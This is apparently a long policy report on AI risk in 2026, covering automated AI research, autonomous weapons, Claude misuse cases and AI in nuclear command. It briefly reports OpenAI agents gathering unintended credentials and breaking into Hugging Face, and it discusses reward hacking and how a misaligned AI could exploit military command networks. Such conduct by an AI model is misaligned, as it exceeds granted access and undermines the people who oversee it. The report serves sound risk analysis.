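The redactions matter more because Anthropic's public account had already differed from its private one. In the risk report it published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two, according to Brinsa. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's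 leading indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR found that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The uncertainty is too large to distinguish Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 from the threshold of 2. Readers of the public report would reasonably have thought Anthropic was clearly below the threshold, when its own figures put it roughly at it.

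METR had been more critical in May, when it reviewed the same part of the February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR objected that the survey's sample was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also said Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

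METR still accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed based on the February evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report also relied heavily on material the public could not see. By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research. The new threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, so it also covers partial acceleration.

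### Forecasts of full automation

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, writes that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) was at least most of a decade away. In an earlier interview on the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2040.

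The main reason was how quickly AI advanced in mathematics. That progress is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI will stall, but mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a proof and mathematicians don't have to wait weeks for a training run. AI research shares some of these advantages, since many improvements show up in a test score, but its experiments cost far more.

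Other forecasters extend the current trend. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks, on the same basis, that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. Both call the extrapolation naive. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But METR also reported that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, and that staff described only "signs of life".

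Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects full automation to take longer. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave a median of 2040, meaning that it is as likely to come after that year as before it. He and Tamay Besiroglu argued in a 2025 podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, that the Industrial Revolution needed much more than mechanical power, since farming, transport, law, finance and cities all changed at about the same time. They argued that very capable AI would likewise be one part of a larger change.

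This argument is more convincing for the whole economy than for AI research, which takes place inside a few companies that control their own tools and can reorganise quickly. It still applies to AI research to some extent, because the work needs chips and electricity from factories and power stations that AI researchers do not run. The two forecasts also differ because full automation is harder to achieve than matching the best researchers.

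They disagree less about the near future than their dates suggest. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Few governments would ignore a one-in-five chance of such an event within about two years. Recent forecasts have also been too low. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt, who has studied the subject more closely than most, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

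### Reporting on models before release

Most AI rules apply when a company releases a model, but the feedback loop runs on models that may never be released. California's SB 53 partly covers these models by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Anthropic has proposed to governments that developers report on automated research at least every six months. That interval may already be too long, because if progress is twice as fast as before, six months brings as much change as a year once did.

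Some of the most useful facts would be simple to report. Brinsa singles out the date when most employees get access to a model, because it shows when the model could have started helping to build its successor. A regulator could collect these dates in confidence, along with test scores and the amount of computing power used for research. Staff surveys would also help if companies ran them better. In May, METR recommended that they use larger samples, more neutral questions and finer answer options.

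### Outside assessors with inside access

In his September essay, Amodei called for evaluators to work inside the leading companies and named METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he also supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

The terms of outside review have improved, but companies still set them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their October review, although it redacted nothing. They worked only from the company's internal risk report. For the November assessment, METR had far more data and the right to say where redactions affected its findings, but it still could not show the public the redacted material.

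Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. If lawmakers kept the evidence secret, they could examine all of it without exposing it to competitors. But a subpoena covers only one company at one time. A standing body with a legal right to the data could compare companies and notice a change in pace within weeks.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability

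On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their models exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

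Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested defining the limit by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If it gives one correct word a probability of one in two and the next a probability of one in eight, the perplexity is also 4, because perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities (the square root of 1/2 × 1/8 is 1/4). Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and, unlike an ordinary benchmark, has no fixed set of questions that a model could answer entirely correctly.

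Four days later, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. But Kaplan argued that perplexity doesn't capture much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily manipulate it. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This can make a model better at research or hacking without making it better at predicting text.

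The last objection is the most serious, because reinforcement learning can also encourage reward hacking. A limit based on perplexity alone could let dangerous abilities keep growing while pushing developers towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan works for a competitor, but the objection holds regardless. A workable agreement would need several metrics, including some that track how much a model speeds up research, and someone outside the companies to check them.

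Tadepalli's analysis favours limiting research compute instead. Chips are easier to count than abilities are to measure, and a limit on them would work even if nobody agreed on how capable a model was. The limit would also slow safety research unless the law exempted it, and an exemption would tempt companies to label ordinary research as safety work. A company could quietly move chips from serving customers to running experiments, so an inspector would have to know how the chips were used as well as how many there were.

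## Autonomous weapons and military robots

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage concluded that AI had chosen the final target, according to NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of reporting by The New York Times. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that human operators had directed the drone beforehand. The investigators work for one side in the war, but they had physical evidence from this attack and several others.

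Ukrainian drones may have killed without an operator about two years earlier. Toggweiler's *Ukraine* describes a test in which a Ukrainian unit used autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers and destroy a lorry. In 2026, the drone developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told New Scientist about the test, but outsiders cannot easily check his account.

### What the drones do by themselves

Jamming explains much of the interest in autonomy. A pilot usually flies an attack drone through a radio link, and a jammer that cuts the link can make the drone useless. Onboard software doesn't need the link. *Без GPS и постоянной связи*, an article from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, lists navigation, target recognition and course correction as tasks that AI helps with under jamming.

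The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that by autumn 2025, Ukrainian troops were using software that locks on to a target and flies the drone the last few hundred metres without a pilot. AI also searched more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month and marked possible targets on a map.

People still make most of the decisions. Pilots fly most drones, and Ukraine's principle is to keep a human in the loop on combat decisions, according to Hunder's *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*. One Ukrainian company makes machine guns that detect and track people automatically but fire only on a person's command, because the software might mistake a Ukrainian soldier for a Russian. No Ukrainian law requires human control, but an expert interviewed in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the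 shots* describes it as a safety measure after cases of faulty recognition.

Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, says drones carry out more than 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure includes piloted drones, so it doesn't measure autonomy. In 2025, a Ukrainian developer told the BBC that thousands of fully autonomous systems could be in place by the end of 2026. But activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said in November that such drones had appeared only in select instances. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

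### Why definitions differ

The US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross define an autonomous weapon roughly as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

The word "selects" is hard to apply. A pilot who marks a particular lorry and lets the drone finish the flight has selected the target, but a commander who sends a drone to attack any lorry it finds on a stretch of road has left the selection to the software. If the Ukrainian investigators are right, the Zaporizhzhia drone was closer to the second case.

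Governments also know that the definition of an autonomous weapon determines what a treaty would ban. In 2018, China proposed a definition with several required conditions, one of which was that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban based on this definition would restrict armies very little. A very broad definition, on the other hand, would include the automatic guns that have protected warships from missiles for decades.

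### Many weapons and few people

Killing thousands of people with conventional weapons has usually required thousands of people to help. If one person could direct hundreds of drones, a much smaller group could kill as many. An army with 10,000 drones needs 10,000 pilots if each flies one drone, but only 200 if each supervises 50.

Russia and Ukraine launch thousands of drones at each other every day. According to Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, AI has raised the accuracy of strikes by small piloted drones from 30–50% to around 80%.

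There is much less evidence that a few people can direct a huge attack. In June 2025, Ukraine struck Russian air bases with about 100 drones, probably with help from AI, but Zelenskyy said each drone had its own operator. A terrorist group would also have to obtain explosives and thousands of drones without attracting attention, since drones do not multiply as a pathogen does. A state or a well-supplied militia is a more plausible attacker, but some drone strikes replace artillery fire, so not all the deaths they cause are additional.

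### The same error in every machine

A flaw in recognition software can make every drone that runs it misread a uniform, whereas a soldier who does so makes a single mistake. If the enemy issues a new winter jacket that was not in the software's training data, hundreds of drones could misidentify the people wearing it on the same morning, before commanders can react to the first few errors.

During the Iraq war in 2003, American batteries of the Patriot, an older air defence system, shot down a British and an American aircraft within eleven days, killing three people. In both cases the system had mistaken an aircraft for a missile, and the crews had little time to check. No known error has spread through a large fleet of autonomous weapons, so the fear that a software fault could cause a massacre is based on cases like these and on the fact that armies copy the same software across many weapons.

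Armies can reduce this danger by introducing updates gradually and using different software in different units. Recalling the weapons is harder. A Ukrainian consultant showed the BBC a Russian drone that neither sent nor received signals, so it could not be jammed, and its own operators could not have called it back.

### Escalation at machine speed

Opposing systems might react to each other faster than commanders can intervene. For example, if one side's drone strayed over a border, the other side's defences might shoot it down, and the first side's software might treat this as an attack and fire at the launcher. This could start a war that nobody had decided to start, even though every system followed its instructions.

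The evidence that autonomous systems could cause unintended escalation is indirect. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones Industrial Average down by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, before prices largely recovered. In a war game that RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One game is weak evidence, and the fighting in Ukraine can't settle the question because Russia and Ukraine were already at war.

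Stock exchanges responded to the 2010 crash with stricter rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Rival armies have no shared authority that could halt both sides, which is a reason to take the danger seriously despite the thin evidence. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, told Reuters that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. An army in that position will be tempted to remove people from those decisions.

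### Power without soldiers' consent

A ruler who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers to obey, and soldiers can refuse. In August 1991, elite Soviet units declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup in Moscow collapsed within days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that fully autonomous weapons would weaken this protection, because constitutional limits on an army depend partly on people refusing illegal orders.

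A soldier's refusal doesn't always stop an order from being carried out. In 1989 a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and other units carried out the crackdown. Still, a ruler who must persuade many people is more likely to meet a refusal than one who needs only a few technicians.

No government has seized power with autonomous weapons, and today's machines still need people to arm, repair and transport them. Such a seizure is therefore the most speculative of the four routes, but it could do the most lasting damage. Unlike the others, it would become more dangerous if the weapons were more accurate and reliable.

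### What could a misaligned AI system do with robots?

A misaligned AI system would gain little from most of today's military robots. A small attack drone flies briefly, and someone has to charge it, load it and carry it to the front. Ukraine's ground robots have supported more than 20,000 missions, including supply runs and medical evacuations, according to Newsday, but they work alongside soldiers who maintain them. These robots cannot keep power stations running or make computer chips, so a system that turned them on people would soon lose the human support it depended on. Drones without a radio link would also be hard to take over after launch.

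An AI system would gain more from access to the networks that direct the weapons. Tsvok wants one operating system that recommends decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command, and unites weapons and data into "one single living organism". If an AI system corrupted those recommendations, it might not need to control any weapon, because officers would carry out its plans. The July 2026 incident at OpenAI showed that agents can gather credentials nobody meant them to have. But there is no public evidence of an AI system trying to take over weapons, and such a system might find money, stolen accounts or human helpers more useful.

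This could change if robots become able to repair and supply one another. Until then, the integration of command networks deserves more attention than the number of robots.

### Weapons programmes that used Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, which also contains the biology and cyber cases, describes six cases of work on conventional weapons. Three were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four cases, users developed software or design documents for weapons. The other two concerned procurement and intelligence gathering.

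In the procurement case, a manager at a Moscow design bureau was buying goods with both civilian and military uses. Claude helped the manager find intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, compare prices and draft letters that concealed the final customer. The manager wrote in briefings that the purpose was to avoid European trade controls, but almost every request looked like ordinary office work, which is why Anthropic finds such activity hard to detect. In the intelligence case, a Chinese user who claimed to lead a three-person team collected public information on foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers, and had Claude compile a 23-page report for senior officials.

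The weapons cases give clearer evidence of what the groups wanted to build than of what they achieved. A Russian freelance team wanted a swarm of drones that could choose human targets and attack without approval. It tested software in simulation and on real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report a working swarm. The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. All four groups already had relevant expertise and equipment, so Claude mainly replaced some of the software engineers they would otherwise have needed.

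Anthropic banned the accounts and has since added filters for weapons development and high-yield explosives. It has begun testing its models on simulated weapons and targeting tasks, and reports consistent progress. Developers' risk lists have no separate entry for autonomous weapons, but at least one developer now monitors conventional weapons. Its bans have limits, because the Yemeni group had already built tools that worked offline and one of the Chinese users was running another model on an internal network.

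### The arguments over a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that software cannot reliably recognise a surrendering soldier or a civilian, and that no one can punish a machine for a war crime. They also want to act before the weapons are too common to regulate. A 1995 treaty set a precedent by banning blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely.

One argument for autonomous weapons is military need. Ukraine is short of soldiers, Russia jams its drones, and a faster interceptor can protect a city from attack. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by UNITED24 Media, an outlet linked to the Ukrainian government, presents the issue as a balance between ethics and survival. Another argument is deterrence, since a country that gives up a useful weapon may invite attack from one that has kept it.

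Precision is a weaker argument for autonomous weapons than it seems. A drone that hits its target 80% of the time causes less stray damage than one that hits 40% of the time, but only if the target is the right one. The accuracy figures from Ukraine mostly describe the final approach to targets that people had chosen, so they are not evidence that software chooses targets well.

A ban would also be hard to verify. Arms control has worked better for objects that inspectors can count. The Ukrainian maker of machine guns told the BBC it could enable automatic fire, so an inspector might find nothing wrong with a gun and its owner could change a setting the next day.

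These arguments are compatible with a narrower rule. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave too unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. Interceptors that shoot down incoming drones could remain legal. Speed matters most for these weapons, and they usually pose the least risk to civilians. Weapons that target vehicles or buildings with soldiers inside would remain a difficult case. Verifying compliance would also remain a problem, but governments could use the rule to judge conduct, as they do with other laws of war.

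### The UN talks of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Before a conference in Geneva in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year.

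The talks ended on 21 November without that mandate. More than 100 states wanted a new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises The Guardian's report. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they have until 2028 to do so.

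Stanciuc holds Russia responsible for the outcome, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to opposition from both Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

The consensus rule makes a strong treaty by 2028 unlikely. Willing states could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The largest military powers might stay out, but a treaty could still discourage manufacturers and the countries that supply them.

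### Rules on human control

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must normally review a new autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces receive it. Some defensive systems are exempt, and the department can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

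The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. It is also internal policy, which the department can change without a vote in Congress. Its main strength is that it forces officials to consider testing and possible failures before anyone uses the weapon.

A stricter rule would require human approval of every target, but approval can become a formality. If a system proposes 960 targets in an eight-hour shift, one officer has 30 seconds for each. A useful rule would therefore also set how much time and information the officer must have, and limit the area and period in which a weapon may search for targets. The United States and China have also discussed human control, mainly over the decisions covered in the next section.

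### Export controls on small computers

*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the Zaporizhzhia drone ran on a small Nvidia computer, which Nvidia does not sell in Russia but buyers can get through resale markets. Hobbyists and factories use such computers for ordinary robots. Governments can hardly keep them out of a country entirely, as the Moscow procurement case also suggests.

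Export controls can still make parts more expensive and deliveries less reliable, which matters to a state that wants tens of thousands of drones. Controls on the largest AI chips would have less effect, because a drone's recognition software can run on a much smaller computer. Governments could achieve more by pursuing the intermediaries who buy in bulk than by trying to control every sale.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

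Anthropic's contracts let the US military use Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Department of Defense, to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February.

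Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy and accepted that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. Amodei objected that frontier models are not yet reliable enough and that the necessary guardrails do not exist. The department declined Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability.

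The government objected to a supplier deciding how the military could use AI. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military", according to Fortune (2026). The concern behind the insult is reasonable, since voters can remove a government but not the head of a supplier. The department also feared that a restricted model might stop working during an operation.

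In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that the company said no American firm had received before. Courts have since disagreed about the designation. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that the measures were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

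On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Morse argued in November that the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

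Even if a developer's limits keep its own model out of weapons, an army can still get autonomous weapons elsewhere. The department can buy from another company, and the software in a small drone need not come from a frontier developer. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which may discourage other suppliers from setting limits.

Amodei has called on Congress to set rules, according to The Singju Post (2026). Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also wants lawmakers to write both limits into law (*Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum*, Future of Life Institute, 2026). Such a law would address the government's fair complaint about unelected executives and bind every supplier equally. It would also bind the Pentagon, which an "any lawful use" standard does not do while the law permits fully autonomous weapons.

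## Nuclear command and crisis decisions

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

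No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Bessent first spoke of "any" military decision and then of "major" military actions, which might not include a drone strike on a single lorry.

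Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The understanding is a welcome sign of intent, but either side could later interpret it to mean almost anything.

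### The narrower promise made in Lima

Two years earlier, in Lima, Peru, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a more limited commitment, affirming that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments recorded this in their written accounts of the meeting. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* reports that it was the first such agreement between the two countries and that China had until then resisted making a public declaration.

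Unofficial talks helped prepare it. American and Chinese experts had been meeting for years to discuss AI and national security, according to Brookings (2025), an American research institute that took part. They found early on that they defined basic terms differently, so they wrote a glossary, which they published three months before the Lima meeting. Among other points, they agreed that humans should stay in control of nuclear launches.

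The Lima statement is in writing but covers only one decision. The Shenzhen understanding may cover every important military decision, but the evidence for it is one official's description. Neither is a treaty, and neither provides for inspections. The Lima promise also required little of either government, because neither was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself. It does not address what AI might do in the minutes before a president decides.

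### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Nuclear command consists of the people, sensors and communication links through which a government detects an attack, decides how to respond and sends orders. AI could help interpret early-warning signals from satellites and radar. Intelligence analysts could use it to search images and intercepted messages for signs that an enemy is preparing to strike. AI could also summarise the situation for a leader and compare possible responses, or keep messages moving when parts of a network fail.

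In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions itself. CNAS (2022) noted that American and Chinese nuclear command systems still required human judgement.

A government might automate a launch if it feared that an enemy could kill its leaders first. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to let a few officers in a bunker order retaliation if the leadership had been destroyed. Automation might also make a threat more believable, since an enemy could not hope that someone would lose their nerve. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited by the political scientist Kenneth Payne, suggest that automation may give threats this advantage. But a leader who automates a launch gives up the power to stop a mistaken one, which few leaders want to do.

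Bad advice is a more likely danger because it can do harm even with every formal rule about human control in force. A president who reads that an attack is "94% likely" may have no time to ask where the number came from. If the president's advisers have all consulted the same model, they may agree for the same wrong reason. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy's military chiefs urged him to attack Cuba and other advisers argued against it. Those discussions, of which 43 hours were recorded, gave Kennedy a chance to hear the objections.

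AI could also leave leaders little time to consider a nuclear response if a conflict escalated at machine speed, which is already a worry with autonomous weapons. Both Chinese and American scholars have raised the possibility of fighting at that pace, according to CNAS (2021).

An AI system might also start the crisis by interfering with a nuclear command network. Washington or Beijing might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to the American and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A government whose warning network had been breached could not wait that long for an explanation, and might not believe it.

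### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. A missile from the American mainland would take about half an hour to arrive. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors within minutes whether the warning was real.

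Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new system. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches either. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

Petrov could not launch anything himself, and more senior officers would have had to believe the warning before the Soviet Union retaliated. Nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war. Relations were extremely tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner weeks earlier, so a confident report of an attack would have reached people who were already nervous.

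Modern software might well have recognised the reflections, so the case does not prove that machines are worse than people at interpreting warnings. Petrov did better than the software of his time because he had reasons for doubt that did not come from the satellites. An AI system that combined all its sources into one score could hide a disagreement between them from the person judging the warning. Its developers would also have to train it on simulations and tests, because there is no recorded nuclear missile attack to use, so nobody could be sure how it would perform in a real one.

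A more accurate warning system can cause more mistakes if people trust it too much. Suppose the old system gives one false alarm every ten years and officers wrongly believe one in 100 of them, which leads to one mistaken report of an attack every 1,000 years. A new system gives one false alarm every 100 years, but officers have learned to rely on it and believe one in five. Mistaken reports now occur every 500 years, twice as often. The new system would be safer only if officers still rejected more than nine in ten of its false alarms.

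### The wargame experiments of 2024

Researchers have used simulated crises to study how language models behave when they play national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. Each simulation had eight fictional countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On each turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike.

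The researchers rated the severity of each action and used the ratings to calculate an escalation score. Some simulations started with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict. All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even when the simulation started peacefully. The simulated countries tended to build up their arms in response to one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. Sudden jumps in escalation were hard to predict.

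These models are now several generations old, and Rivera and colleagues warn that the details of the models' instructions probably affected the results. But the experiment showed that a model trained to be harmless in conversation could still choose violence when told to act as a head of government.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more detailed test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games totalling 329 turns. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Each model played against each of the other two six times and against a copy of itself once.

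Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A choice had a small chance of becoming a more extreme one, and only the side that made the choice learned that the change was accidental.

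Payne measured how far the models escalated, how well they predicted each other and how often their actions matched their announcements. In the table, "tactical" means limited nuclear strikes and "strategic" means attacks on the opponent's homeland. The win figures exclude games in which a model played itself.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
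| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Reached at least a strategic threat | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes led the other side to de-escalate. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing.

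GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore its threats, and it lost every game. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. It reached all-out war twice, both times because the accident rule escalated an already extreme choice, whereas Gemini once chose all-out war deliberately.

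A developer that safety-tested GPT-5.2 only without deadlines would have judged it far more peaceful than it was under time pressure. However, the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the story.

### Why a simulated game is weak evidence

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Nuclear fighting wore down both armies, but the victory conditions did not count civilian deaths. A model that used a nuclear weapon may therefore have been playing the game well, and its refusal to make concessions is less surprising because conceding meant losing ground. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk.

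Payne replies that the script cannot explain everything, because all the models had the same instructions and still behaved very differently. This is convincing evidence that models differ, but much weaker evidence of how often any of them would recommend a nuclear strike to a real government, where officials could question the advice and leaders would face the consequences. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

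Neither experiment compared the models with human players. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that did, using a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The language models were significantly more aggressive than the national security experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario. The comparison makes the concern about escalation more credible, though the experts were also playing a game.

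Payne writes, "No one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions." The experiments are more relevant to a military planner who asks a model for options during a crisis. They give that planner good reason to check whether the advice changes when the prompt mentions a deadline.

### Could AI make deterrence less stable?

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack. Countries protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons on submarines and on launchers that move by road. If AI could find these forces by combining satellite images, sonar recordings and other data, an enemy might hope to destroy them all in a first strike.

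Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea and an enemy has an independent 50% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all ten is about 0.1%. If better detection raises the chance for each submarine to 90%, the chance of finding them all rises to about 35%. Even then, at least one submarine would probably survive, and one can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The odds of survival would be worse if a single breakthrough exposed every submarine of the same design.

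After finding the defender's nuclear forces, the attacker would also have to destroy them all at almost the same moment. The defender could use decoys, quieter engines or AI of its own to keep them hidden. A successful first strike against a large nuclear power therefore still seems very unlikely, though countries with small arsenals are more vulnerable.

A government that believes an enemy's new detection system can find its weapons may plan to launch them as soon as it receives a warning, before the enemy can hit them. It may also let more junior officers give the order. Either step makes a false alarm like the one in 1983 more dangerous, even if the detection system doesn't work.

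Supporters of AI in warning systems have a strong reply, because many past nuclear scares came from poor information. Software that compares several sensors could recognize a reflection or a faulty signal as a false alarm sooner. Better intelligence could reassure a government that a rival's exercise was not preparation for an attack. If analysis took two minutes instead of seven, a leader would have five more minutes to think.

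Both arguments can be right, because they concern different uses of AI. Using AI to check a warning gives leaders time and reasons to wait. But if a country uses AI to track an enemy's submarines, that enemy has a reason to act quickly. A country cannot easily prove to a rival that it is using AI only to check warnings.

### Written commitments to human control

Stokes (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, proposes extending the Lima commitment to other nuclear powers and working out how to implement and verify it. France and the United Kingdom have issued similar statements, so the countries left to persuade would be Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

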